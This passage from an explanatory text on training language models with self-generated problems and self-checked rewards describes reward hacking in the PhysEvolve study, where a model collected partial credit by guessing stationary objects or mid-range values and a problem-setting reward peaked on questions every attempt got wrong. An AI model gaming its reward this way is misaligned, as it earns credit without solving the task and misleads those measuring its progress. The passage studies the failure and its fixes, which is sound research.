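He, Zuo and colleagues treat this as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the verdicts come from the model being trained, so nothing outside it stops them from becoming more permissive. Countdown is also so easy to check that a few lines of code would do it perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve by training on its own verdicts when checking is this simple. It provides little evidence about science questions, where a check may need as much knowledge as the solution.

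### When partial credit rewards wrong answers

Even a check against the true answer can encourage reward hacking if the grading is loose. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEvolve*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and video as well as text, on physics problems it generated. The model writes a program that describes a scene with moving objects, and a simulator computes what happens. The same model then answers questions about the scene.

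The first, naive version gave answers partial credit for being close to the simulated value. The model could collect this credit by repeatedly guessing that an object was stationary or by giving a mid-range value. The average reward rose steadily while the share of exactly correct answers stayed near zero.

Partial credit also distorted the choice of problems. The role that sets problems earns

1 − 2|a − 0.5|,

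where a is the solver's average score. Much like R-Zero's reward, this is meant to favour problems that split the solver's attempts, so it is highest at a = 0.5. But if every attempt is wrong and each earns half credit, the average is also 0.5, and the problem gets the full reward of 1. With exact grading, the average would be 0 and so would the reward.

Hu and colleagues therefore turned the problems into multiple-choice questions with one correct option. The simulator determined the answer, and the method discarded questions where the outcomes were nearly equal, such as speeds that differed by less than 0.3 metres per second. They also ran some scenes twice, once as written and once with an object removed, so that the model could practise predicting the effect of a change. The naive version ran each scene only once and produced no such questions in 100 rounds.

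Compared with the untrained model, the full method raised accuracy by 8.8 points on questions about thrown objects in one benchmark. In another, which includes cloth and fluids, it raised accuracy by 7.4 points on questions about removing an object. The gains on real-world video were smaller, at about 2.5 points for anticipating events and 2.3 for predicting the effects of interventions. The training scenes contain only rigid bodies, so the simulator cannot correct the model's errors about how softer materials behave.

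Exact grading can also reward wrong reasoning. With four options, random guessing scores 0.25 on average, so the formula above would give the problem-setter 0.5 for a question the solver doesn't understand at all.
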